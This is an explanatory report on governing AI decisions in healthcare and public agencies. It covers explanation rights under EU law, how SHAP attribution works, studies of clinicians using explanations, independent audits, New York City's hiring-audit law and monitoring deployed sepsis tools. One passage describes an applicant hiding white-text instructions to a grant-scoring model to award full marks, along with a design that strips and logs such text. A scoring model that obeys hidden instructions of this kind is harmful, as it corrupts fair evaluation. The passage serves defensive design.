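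The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the date Article 86 starts to apply, and the legislators did not postpone it. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, and the grace period exempts most systems already on the market by then. A deployer could therefore argue that it does not yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Until a court decides this, people in the EU would do better to rely on data protection law where it applies.

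In the leading case on that law, C-203/22, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to say how different data would have changed the result, as the strong letter does. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

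This right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. However, having a person sign off on a decision doesn't always exempt it. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 ruling that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender or other business "draws strongly" on it. The right probably doesn't cover decisions in which a caseworker seriously weighs a score alongside other evidence, but Article 86 should eventually cover them.

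In the United States, state laws on insurance review mostly regulate who decides and contain few rules on what patients are told. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed clinician to judge whether care is medically necessary and requires any AI tool to take account of the patient's circumstances. Insurers must disclose their use of AI in their written policies, but SB 1120 does not require them to mention it in a refusal letter. Texas's SB 815, in force since September 2025, bars reviewers from using an automated system to make any part of an adverse decision. State insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through work.

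### How feature attribution works

Clinicians and caseworkers often see an explanation beside each output. The usual kind, feature attribution, divides the score among the inputs. One popular method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. SHAP estimates what the model would predict from only some of the inputs, then averages how much adding each input changes the prediction, across every possible order of adding them.

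Suppose a sepsis model has two inputs and predicts a 10% risk for the average patient. For one patient, it would predict 20% from her low blood pressure alone, 40% from her doctor's order for a blood culture alone, and 60% from both.

| Order in which the inputs are added | Blood pressure adds | Culture order adds |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, then culture order | 10 points | 40 points |
| Culture order, then blood pressure | 20 points | 30 points |
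| Average | 15 points | 35 points |

The two averages add up to the 50 points that separate this patient from the average one. With *n* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

v(S) is the model's expected prediction given only the inputs in the set S, and the sum covers every set that leaves out *i*. The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so software often has to estimate the result from a sample of these sets. For X-rays and other images, similar methods produce a heatmap, which colours the areas that influenced the score most.

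Some explanations misdescribe the model, but even an accurate one may not reveal that the model is wrong. The table above correctly attributes most of the score to the culture order, but it can't show whether the patient has sepsis, or whether a doctor's suspicion should count as evidence in a tool meant to alert doctors. If dehydration had caused the low blood pressure, the table would look the same. A heatmap centred on the lungs likewise shows which area affected the score, but not whether the model interpreted it correctly.

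### Whether explanations help staff catch errors

A randomised experiment published in JAMA in 2023 tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The Hospitalist reports that Jabbour and colleagues ran it across 13 US states and showed AI predictions with explanations to 226 clinicians and without explanations to the other 231. The explanations were heatmaps on chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether patients described in short case histories had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia.

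| Change in accuracy compared with no AI | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, explanations improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have had no effect, and even at the top of that range they would have recovered less than two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the bias. The heatmaps made the bias easy to see. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one that highlights a patient's bones, because the model was predicting age rather than pneumonia. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have. The clinicians worked from case histories, so the results may differ on a ward, where staff can examine the patient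 but have less time to study a heatmap.

Later experiments have had mixed results:

- *Brain scans.* *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and explanations. The last step was not statistically significant.
- *Skin cancer, 2024.* In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and explanations produced no significant further gain.
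- *Skin cancer, 2025.* In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. However, 20 of the 76 did worse with them.

Explanations can thus add a little accuracy in some tasks, but helping staff reject bad advice is harder. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) examined that problem with simulated sepsis patients. Intensive care doctors received safe and unsafe treatment recommendations from an AI system, along with explanations. They looked longer at the unsafe recommendations, but paid no noticeably greater attention to the explanations for them than to those for the safe ones.

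Explanations seem more useful to the people who test a model than to the staff who use it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care. Examining the model showed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted death. An analyst who finds that pattern across thousands of patients can see that the model will fail if visiting habits change, but a nurse who sees it beside one patient's score may find it reasonable.

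A hospital should therefore not list bedside explanations as its safeguard against bias. Staff will probably gain more from a plain warning based on local tests. For a sepsis tool with the 33% sensitivity that Michigan researchers measured, the warning could read: "This tool misses two in three patients with sepsis. If you are worried about a patient, act even if there is no alert."

### What disclosure does to trust

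Some organisations worry that patients will trust them less if they admit to using AI. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, found some support for this concern in a survey of 1,455 people. Respondents preferred AI-drafted replies to human ones by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale. But when the survey named the author, they were less satisfied with AI replies than with human ones. Overall satisfaction stayed above 75% whoever the author was.

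Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found a similar effect. They gave people identical medical advice but varied the label saying who had produced it. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they believed AI was involved, even alongside a doctor.

Both studies asked people to judge text in a survey, so they can't show how disclosure affects a long relationship with a doctor. The lower ratings are also a weak argument for not telling patients. If patients rate a message lower once they know AI wrote it, authorship matters to them, and a hospital that hides it to protect its ratings is taking advantage of their ignorance.

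Most replies that AI drafts and a doctor sends need no label under California's AB 3030 or Article 50 of the EU AI Act. AB 3030 exempts messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed, and Article 50 doesn't cover AI text that reaches the patient through a person. A hospital can still add one line: "Dr Lee wrote this reply with the help of an AI program and checked it before sending." It must first make sure that its doctors have time to check each reply.

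### Respect, fatigue and shifted responsibility

Better accuracy is only one reason to tell people about a decision. A person who loses income or treatment has to live with the result, and refusing to give her reasons fails to respect her as a person. The law has long recognised this. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients timely and adequate notice of its reasons before it ends their benefits. That duty applies even if the state's decision is correct. If few people read or use these notices, that would be a reason to write them better, but people would still have a right to receive them.

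This argument is much stronger for explanations and instructions on contesting a decision than for general notices of use. During a single hospital stay, AI may be used in the appointment system, the scanner, the doctor's notes and the sepsis tool. A separate notice for each would add four forms that compete for the patient's attention with instructions about medicines, the crowding-out that Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe. A hospital can reduce the burden by publishing one list of its tools, mentioning it at admission, and giving individual notice only when a system's output contributed to a refusal, a delay or a serious change in care. Because the hospital then judges which cases qualify, someone outside the treating team should check a sample of its decisions.

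Individual notices also fail to reach some of the people who most need them. If the hospital notified only patients who triggered an alert, it would reach none of the 469 patients with sepsis whom the tool missed in the earlier worked example. The hospital has to find these patients by reviewing its own cases, and then tell them that the tool missed their sepsis.

A more serious objection is that notices can shift responsibility to the recipient. Once an agency has told claimants how to object, it may blame them for every error they don't contest, or take a low number of objections as proof that the system works. People who are ill, frightened or short of money are the least likely to object. The agency should therefore check a random sample of uncontested refusals itself. If 12 of 200 are wrong, the error rate among uncontested refusals is about 6%. If the agency finds that the program often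 counts loans as wages, it should reopen other cases with the same pattern without waiting for those claimants to object.

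## Commissioning an independent audit and judging its result

When an agency checks a sample of its own refusals, its staff will probably overlook mistakes they have always made, such as treating regular payments from relatives as wages. In an independent audit, people outside the agency review the cases.

There are two kinds of AI audit. A process audit examines how an organisation manages its AI, such as who approves a system, who tests each update and who reads complaints. An audit of system behaviour measures what the system does, such as how often it gets a person's income wrong. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) argues that an evaluation should cover both, because each gives an incomplete picture. An agency can follow exemplary procedures and still run a poor model, or run an accurate model with no way of noticing when its accuracy falls.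 Buyers sometimes mistake one kind of audit for the other. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers procedures and gives no error rate for any product.

### Writing the brief

Suppose a housing agency commissions an audit of the program that estimates applicants' income from their bank statements. The agency should settle eight points in writing before the auditor starts.

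| Step | What to settle | Sign of a weak audit |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The program's version, the offices and months covered, and what caseworkers do with the estimate | The auditor examines the software but no refusals |
| Criteria | What counts as a serious error, and the highest acceptable rate | "In line with good practice" |
| Auditor | Who chooses and pays the auditor, and what else the auditor sells to the agency or provider | The provider chose the auditor |
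| Access | Documents, a test account, case files, data and, if necessary, code | The auditor saw only a demonstration |
| Sampling | The list the auditor draws cases from, how many, and from which groups | The agency picked the files |
| Findings | Counts with their uncertainty, the evidence for each finding, and what the auditor could not check | A single overall "pass" |
| Response | A named official who answers each finding by a set date, and a retest | "Management notes the report" |
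| Publication | What the agency will publish, and when, whatever the result | The agency can veto publication |

The agency, not the auditor, has to set the highest acceptable error rate, because how many wrongful refusals to tolerate is a policy decision. It has to set this limit before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose one that they meet.

### Choosing the auditor and deciding who pays

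Internal auditors know the organisation and can get records quickly, so they can find problems early. But they report to managers who may want to keep the system. Contracted auditors come from outside, but they depend on the client for access, their fee and often the next contract. Adversarial auditors, such as journalists and academic researchers, choose their own questions and publish without anyone's permission. They usually have the least access, which is why outsiders could only partly reconstruct COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.

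An auditor paid by the party it audits has a reason to go easy on it. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring algorithms, cites research on air pollution which found that both regulated firms and third-party auditors reported false data. It is better for a hospital to pay for an audit of its sepsis tool than for the tool's provider to do so, but the hospital is not neutral either, since managers who have just bought the tool would also prefer a clean report.

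Several measures reduce the pressure on the auditor. The client can agree in advance to pay a fixed fee whatever the result. A regulator or purchasing group can choose the auditor. A second auditor can recheck a small share of the cases. The contract can also bar the auditor from selling other services to the provider for a few years.

### What each kind of access can show

| Evidence | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
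|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the provider says it tested, on whom, and whether its claims are consistent | Whether the claims are true |
| Queries to the system | How the output changes when the auditor changes one input | How often such inputs occur in real cases |
| Records of real decisions | Error rates, differences between groups, how often caseworkers overrule the program | Why the program makes its errors |
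| Internal access to code, model and training data | The cause of an error, and whether the provider tested the model on cases it had trained on | What staff do with the output |

In the housing case, the documents might state that the program can recognise loans. The auditor could check this by submitting 100 invented bank statements that contain loans. If the program counts 30 of the loans as wages, the claim is false, but the auditor needs real case files to find out how many applicants this has harmed. The auditor might then find the cause in the training data, for example that the people who labelled it marked every regular payment as wages.

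Records of real decisions are usually the most valuable evidence, but the auditor has to determine the right answer in each case. To check the program's estimate of an applicant's income, a reviewer has to work out the income again, preferably without seeing the estimate, which could sway the result. For the sepsis tool, clinicians would review patient records without seeing the alerts.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. The rules leave most of these decisions to the auditor, so two auditors could both comply after doing very different amounts of work.

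### Qualified transparency and the trade-secret objection

Providers often refuse access, saying it would expose business secrets. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* (Fehr, Jaramillo-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem with three medical AI tools whose developers had volunteered for the assessment. The tools scored 59%, 67% and 67% for the completeness of the answers to 67 questions. Business constraints were a major obstacle, although a tool also lost points for tests its developer had never done. The paper concludes that outside assessment may be infeasible where companies cannot disclose enough.

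The legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed a way around this, called qualified transparency. Expert overseers get full access to a system, and the law binds them to keep what they see confidential. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, argues that the EU's AI Act puts this idea into law, with different levels of access for different overseers:

| Overseer | What it may see of a high-risk system | What else it may do |
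|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that police products on sale | All documentation the Act requires; training, validation and test data; source code as a last resort | Inspect premises unannounced |
| Notified bodies, the accredited organisations that assess products before sale | Largely the same documents and data, and some model parameters, but no source code | Require more tests or run their own |
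| Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection authorities and ombudsmen | Documentation on Annex III systems that they need for their work | Ask a market surveillance authority to organise tests |

A market surveillance authority can see source code only if it makes a reasoned request, it needs the code to assess conformity, and tests and audits based on the other information have proved insufficient. The Commission's original proposal would also have let notified bodies see source code. Söderlund suggests that legislators removed this provision because providers doubted that notified bodies would keep the code secret.

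The Act largely avoids arguments over what counts as a trade secret. As Söderlund explains, it lists the information that providers must give to overseers, whether or not it is secret, and requires overseers to protect it. EU trade-secret law allows this because it lets other laws require disclosure to public authorities in the public interest. A provider therefore cannot use a trade-secret claim to keep the listed information from a regulator, but hospitals and the auditors they hire still have to negotiate for access.

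There are good reasons to keep some material from the public, since competitors could copy published code, fraudsters could exploit detailed rules, and training data may contain patients' records. These risks justify limiting who sees the material, but not excluding every independent examiner. They are also weak reasons for hiding results, because knowing that a sepsis model misses one case in five doesn't let anyone copy it. A sensible rule is to give overseers the code and data in confidence and publish the error rates.

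The main weakness of qualified transparency is that the public can't tell whether the overseer did its job. Söderlund retells Pasquale's example of the US Federal Trade Commission, which investigated whether Google had manipulated search results to favour its own services. The commission closed the case despite a recommendation to sue, and published only a short statement. Pasquale suspected that political appointees had overruled the investigators, but outsiders could not check. Overseers can reduce this problem by publishing which systems they examined, what access they used and what they concluded.

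Söderlund also warns that market surveillance authorities will have a very wide remit and may lack money and experts, as happened with EU data protection enforcement. Neither problem will be fully visible until December 2027, when the first high-risk duties start to apply.

### Proving which model ran

An agency may also want to prove that it used an approved model without showing anyone the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a method for agencies that use a language model to help score research grants. It relies on hashes, short codes that are computed from a file and change if the file is altered. It also needs a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip that even the machine's operator cannot read or change.

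1. When the agency adopts its scoring policy, it signs and publishes the hashes of the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software.
2. For each application, the system records the hash of the original file, removes hidden text and other invisible content, and records the hash of the cleaned version.
3. The chip computes hashes of everything it has loaded and signs the result. An outside verifier compares this with the published list.
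4. The model scores the application inside the protected area, which then signs the scores together with all the hashes and the time.
5. The signed record goes into a log in which any later change or deletion is detectable.

The cleaning step is there because an applicant could hide an instruction to the model in white text, such as an instruction to award full marks. The system records anything suspicious it finds, so an auditor can see the attempt.

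An appeal board could use the record to detect a substituted model, an edited score or an altered application. The record does not show whether the model is accurate or fair, or whether the rubric rewards the right qualities. Its reliability also depends on the chip maker's security, and the cleaning step may miss new ways of hiding instructions. An agency that controls the list of approved hashes is approving its own choices, so Bicakci would prefer an independent custodian. An agency could also score the same application several times and log only the result it preferred, unless the system forces it to log every run.

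Bicakci's design is untested, and he advises agencies to measure its overhead in their own setting. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a computation ran correctly, would give a stronger guarantee, but he considers them currently impractical for large language models.

He wants to keep the rubric secret so that applicants cannot write for the model instead of for scientific merit. Secrecy would be wrong for benefits decisions, because claimants are entitled to know the rules that decide their case, and the method would work equally well with a published rubric. For most hospitals, the version number that the draft contract terms attach to every output is enough. The cryptographic proof becomes worthwhile when someone has a motive to falsify that number, for example in a lawsuit over a missed diagnosis.

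### When the AI Act requires an outside body

Before a high-risk system goes on sale in the EU, it has to go through a conformity assessment. An outside body does this for some systems, while providers assess others themselves.

A notified body must take part in assessing Annex I products if product law already requires one. Söderlund writes that medical device law requires one for software that makes or recommends decisions, which would include the sepsis tool. Providers of most Annex III systems, such as those that assess benefit claims, follow an internal procedure with no outside check. Biometric systems are a partial exception. Their providers can choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or equivalent EU specifications, and most of the standards are still unfinished.

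Söderlund questions this division, since a system that decides on social benefits or supports the police may be as dangerous as many medical devices. The Commission said it wanted to limit the burden on companies and on notified bodies, which needed time to build capacity. That is a fair reason to start slowly, because overloaded assessors would do poor work. But it means people on benefits initially get less protection than patients. The Commission can extend outside assessment to more Annex III systems without a new law.

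Assessment by a notified body also has limits. The provider can choose any suitable notified body in the EU and pays for the assessment, so the auditor again depends on the company it audits for income. The body examines how the model performs on particular data, but the model may fail on other data or after an update. Medical device law partly addresses this by requiring further audits, in some cases at least once a year. But a notified body does not examine the threshold a hospital has chosen or how its nurses respond to alerts.

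A buyer should therefore find out who did the assessment. If the provider assessed its own system, "conforms to the AI Act" is the provider's own claim, and the buyer has more reason to commission an audit of the system's behaviour.

### How many cases to check

Suppose the auditor of the housing program draws 300 decisions at random, reviews them fully and finds no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance that *n* random cases contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

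*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an auditor finds no errors in 300 randomly drawn cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 0.99%, or about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no errors. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this limit.

| Cases checked | Serious errors found | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
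| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 2 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 15 | 0 | 18% |

A finding of "no errors" can be less reassuring than it sounds. If the agency makes 50,000 decisions a year, a serious error rate of 1% would mean 500 people with seriously wrong decisions. The finding is even less reassuring when the sample is small. If one decision in 200 is seriously wrong, a sample of 50 will contain no serious errors 78% of the time.

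The last row of the table matters most for fairness. If 15 of the 300 applicants are self-employed, for example, the audit cannot rule out a serious error rate of 18% among them. To bring that group's bound down to 1%, the auditor needs about 300 self-employed applicants. Since they make up 5% of all applicants, a general sample would need about 6,000 cases to include that many. Drawing 300 directly from the self-employed leaves far fewer cases to review. If the agency has fewer than 300 such cases, the auditor can check them all.

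The same applies to types of decision. If one application in ten ends in refusal, a random sample of 300 decisions will include only about 30 refusals, and finding no errors among those gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the error rate for refusals. An agency that mainly fears wrongful refusals should have the auditor sample refusals separately.

These figures assume that the auditor draws cases at random from a complete list and recognises every serious error. If the agency picks the files, the calculation is meaningless. If the reviewers notice only 80% of serious errors, the bound for 300 clean cases rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

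### Turning evidence into findings

A finding should state what is wrong, how many people it affects, what evidence supports it and what would fix it. A finding might read, "The program counted loans as wages in 9 of 300 refusals. In 7 of those 9, the applicant qualified for support. The agency should have a caseworker check every payment from a private person before it refuses support." A named official can respond to a finding this specific, and the auditor can later test whether the fix worked.

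Kim and colleagues built a prototype for assessments of this kind. The assessor interviews people in six roles, from leaders and developers to users and affected people, and collects data, code, models and documents. The assessor then uses a rubric to grade each stage of the system's life, from the original idea to monitoring, on both process and outcomes. The final report gives the whole system one of four grades:

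1. The assessor did not have enough access.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets baseline expectations, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.
4. The system follows best practice.

The rubric's best feature is its grade for inadequate access. If an assessor is refused the data, that refusal becomes the published result, whereas the assessor might otherwise write a vague but positive report. The rubric's equal weighting of its subcategories suits hospitals and benefits agencies less well, because good paperwork cannot make up for an unsafe alert threshold.

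The researchers tried the prototype on a company's tool for tagging documents and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. In interviews, staff said that the company had built its tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI, and had not adequately consulted the intended users. The interviews also showed that a user at the housing agency had no way to find out how the model affected the people it was meant to help.

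The evidence for the prototype is thin. The researchers interviewed 11 people about the two systems, none from the affected public, as well as six outside experts. They examined no data, performance results or documents in either pilot, so they did not test the half of the method that deals with outcomes. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, helped fund the work. One expert could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to such an assessment. If that reaction is typical, few organisations will volunteer unless a law or a large customer requires it.

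### What happened when New York City made audits compulsory

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the best available test of compulsory audits with public results. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online, and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70. US employment practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can comply by publishing a very low ratio. It also does not require the auditor to test whether the tool picks good candidates, and a tool that selected people at random would have a ratio close to 1.

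For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched 391 employers' websites for the required documents in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour per employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). These figures may not describe all employers today, because the sample was mainly employers that hire Cornell University graduates and the law was only a few months old.

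The low numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. Each employer also judges for itself whether the law applies, and of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it did not apply to them. An employer with no report might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell compliance from violation.

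The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed two ratios below 0.8. Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation, while a published bad result could help applicants win a discrimination case worth far more.

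The reports also left out 20% of the impact ratios, most of them for Indigenous people, because the groups made up less than 2% of the data. The city allowed this because small numbers give unreliable results. Publishing the count with its uncertainty would have been better, since readers could then see that the audit had established almost nothing about these groups.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's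 technology office. It depended on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

The department accepted most of the recommendations and promised to interview companies and have them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. It may now do more. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a commissioner who is tougher on enforcement in general.

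### What carries over to hospitals and public agencies

The New York experience suggests several rules for anyone who designs or commissions compulsory audits:

- *Record exemptions.* An organisation that decides a system is exempt should have to register that decision and the reason, as the EU requires under Article 6(3). Outsiders can then tell an exempt system from a missing report.
- *Publish in one place.* New York has no central collection of reports, and the students clicked through an average of 19 pages in search of each one. A register entry could link to the audit.
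- *Give the auditor access to the provider's material.* New York's law binds employers but not the companies that build the tools, so auditors often lack the training data and the inner workings. Hospitals face the same problem and should settle access before they sign a purchase contract.
- *Attach a duty to the result.* If publishing a bad result only exposes an organisation to lawsuits, it will try not to publish. The law or contract should set a limit and say what must happen when a system exceeds it.
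- *Audit the regulator.* Without the Comptroller's review, the public would have had only the department's figure of one problem in 32 companies.

New York's law relies partly on job seekers avoiding employers with biased tools. Patients and benefit claimants rarely have that choice, so public audit results will protect them only if a regulator, manager or court acts on the results. Hospitals can audit accuracy as well as selection rates because they usually find out later whether a patient had sepsis, while employers seldom learn how a rejected applicant would have performed.

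City & State (2026) reports on a separate review of how New York City's own agencies use AI. The Comptroller found that, by April 2026, the city had only partly carried out recommendations made in 2023. Some risk assessments were voluntary, and the city relied on agencies to report which AI tools they used. An auditor who samples only from the agencies' list will miss any tools they left out, so the auditor should first check the list for omissions.

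## Monitoring after deployment and reporting incidents

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditor selected the cases. The system's accuracy can change the following month, even if nobody modifies the model.

### Why the evidence goes out of date

A deployed system can become less accurate because of covariate shift, a change in the mix of people it assesses. If a hospital opens a cancer ward, its sepsis tool has to score many patients whose blood counts are abnormal because of chemotherapy. Another cause is concept drift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. If a new law exempts a lodger's rent from income, a housing agency's program should stop counting that rent when it assesses the same bank statement. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that the US system for reporting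 device incidents has no way to record either kind of change.

The way data are recorded can change even when the population stays the same. A laboratory may start reporting a result in different units, or a software upgrade may rename a field so that the model treats every value in it as missing.

Providers also update their products. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software-version updates. Not every update changes the model, but a buyer should check that the test results are for the version it runs.

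Staff also adapt to the tool. Nurses who have answered hundreds of false alerts may answer the next one more slowly, and others may stop looking for sepsis themselves because they expect the tool to find it. Healthcare Management's *AI regulatory framework programme for medical devices secures funding* reports that over-reliance was one of the risks highlighted in the pilot of AI Airlock, a programme in which the UK's medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) tests ways of regulating AI. Patients can get worse care even when the model remains as accurate as before, so a hospital also has to measure what staff do.

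### How treatment distorts measured accuracy

Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and the tool flags 80 of them. Doctors give antibiotics promptly and prevent sepsis in 30 of the 80. The records then show 70 cases of sepsis, 50 of which the tool flagged, so its measured sensitivity is 50 ÷ 70, or 71%, instead of 80%. The 30 alerts that did the most good count as false alarms. This example deliberately uses a large effect, but a smaller one could still lead a hospital to switch off a useful tool.

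Treatment can also make a tool look more accurate than it is, as when the orders an alert prompts count as evidence of sepsis. Uneven checking has a similar effect. An agency that investigates only the benefit claims its program flags will find no fraud among the others, and could report a sensitivity of 100% even if the program missed fraudulent claims.

To correct for uneven checking, reviewers should examine a random sample of both flagged and unflagged cases without seeing the system's output, using a definition of a case that doesn't depend on what staff ordered. This review will still miss cases that treatment prevented. A hospital can look for that effect by tracking deaths and transfers to intensive care, although many other things affect both. Withholding some alerts at random would give a clearer answer, but it is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alerts help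 patients.

### A monitoring plan

The hospital should agree on the plan before the tool goes live, when nobody has a result to defend yet. The numbers below are examples for a sepsis tool.

| Measure | Owner | Review interval | Alarm level | Who can suspend the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or implausible inputs | IT lead | Daily | More than 5% of scores lack a recent blood count | IT lead |
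| Number of alerts | Data analyst | Weekly | Fewer than 31 or more than 54 per 250 patients | Senior doctor on duty |
| Time from alert to assessment | Ward manager | Monthly | Median above 30 minutes | Medical director |
| Sensitivity in reviewed cases | Clinical safety lead | Every 100 confirmed cases | Below 72% | Medical director |
| Sensitivity and false alerts by patient group | Clinical safety lead | Yearly | A gap larger than chance would explain | Medical director |
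| Reports from staff | Patient safety officer | Within one working day | Any serious harm in which the tool may have played a part | Senior doctor on duty |

The first two measures need no diagnoses, so they can expose a broken data feed within days. The range for alerts assumes that the tool normally flags 17% of patients. At that rate, it should flag about 43 patients in a week with 250, and the number will usually fall between 31 and 54 if it varies only by chance.

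Hospital staff should have the authority to suspend the tool without the provider's consent. They also need a fallback, because a ward that has relied on alerts for two years may no longer have a routine for finding sepsis without them. A benefits agency can use the same plan with different measures, such as the share of refusals overturned on appeal and the error rate in a random sample of uncontested refusals.

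### How long an alarm can take

Suppose local validation found a sensitivity of 80%. In a batch of 100 confirmed sepsis cases, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points. An alarm set two standard errors below 80% would go off when a batch's sensitivity falls below 72%. If the true sensitivity is still 80%, about 2% of batches will fall below that level by chance.

Now suppose the true sensitivity drops to 70%. The standard error becomes √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or 4.58 points, and the alarm goes off if the tool flags 71 or fewer of the 100 cases. In the usual normal approximation, the cut-off lies halfway between 71 and 72:

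(71.5 − 70) ÷ 4.58 ≈ 0.33 standard errors above the mean

The probability of detecting the decline in any one batch is about 63%, so more than a third of batches would look acceptable even though the tool now misses 30 patients in every 100 instead of 20.

At 25 confirmed cases a month, each batch takes four months to collect. If the drop happens at the start of a batch, the hospital has a 63% chance of an alarm within four months, 86% within eight and 95% within a year. After a year, the tool has missed about 30 more patients than the hospital expected.

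A higher alarm level finds the drop sooner but produces more false alarms:

| Alarm level | Batches with a false alarm (true sensitivity 80%) | Batches that reveal a fall to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 72% | 2% | 63% |
| Below 75% | 9% | 84% |
| Below 77% | 19% | 92% |

For a serious illness, two alert levels are better than one. A result below 75% could start a review of the missed cases, and one below 72% could go to the medical director for a decision on suspension. A false alarm means spending some days reading patient records, but overlooking a real decline is much worse. Hospitals that run the same version could also pool their cases. Four similar hospitals would fill a batch in a month, although pooled figures can hide a fault at one of them.

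### What to log

To find the cause of an alarm, or to answer a patient who asks why nobody treated her, staff have to reconstruct individual decisions. For each output, the deployer should log:

- the time, the case number, the model version and the threshold
- the inputs as the system received them, including gaps
- the output, and what staff saw on the screen
- who saw it, what they did and, if they overrode it, why
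- the final decision, and any appeal or correction

The deployer should save the inputs because records change. A laboratory may correct a result the next day, and anyone who reruns the model on the corrected record may get a different score from the one the nurse saw. For a language model, the log should also include the full prompt, the documents supplied and the response, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Such logs hold sensitive data, so the deployer should restrict access to them. It should also keep them for at least as long as people can appeal or sue. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of only six months for deployers.

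### When AI interactions are US federal records

US agencies' duties are less clear. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, dated 21 August 2026, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether something is a record depends on how it is used, for example whether staff relied on it in a decision, circulated it or put it into an agency system.

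| Material | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs saved in an agency system and used for official business | Record |
| AI meeting summary that staff circulate | Record |
| Models or code written by or for the agency | Record |
| Tests and audits of AI systems | Record |
| Research queries that an employee never uses | Not a record |
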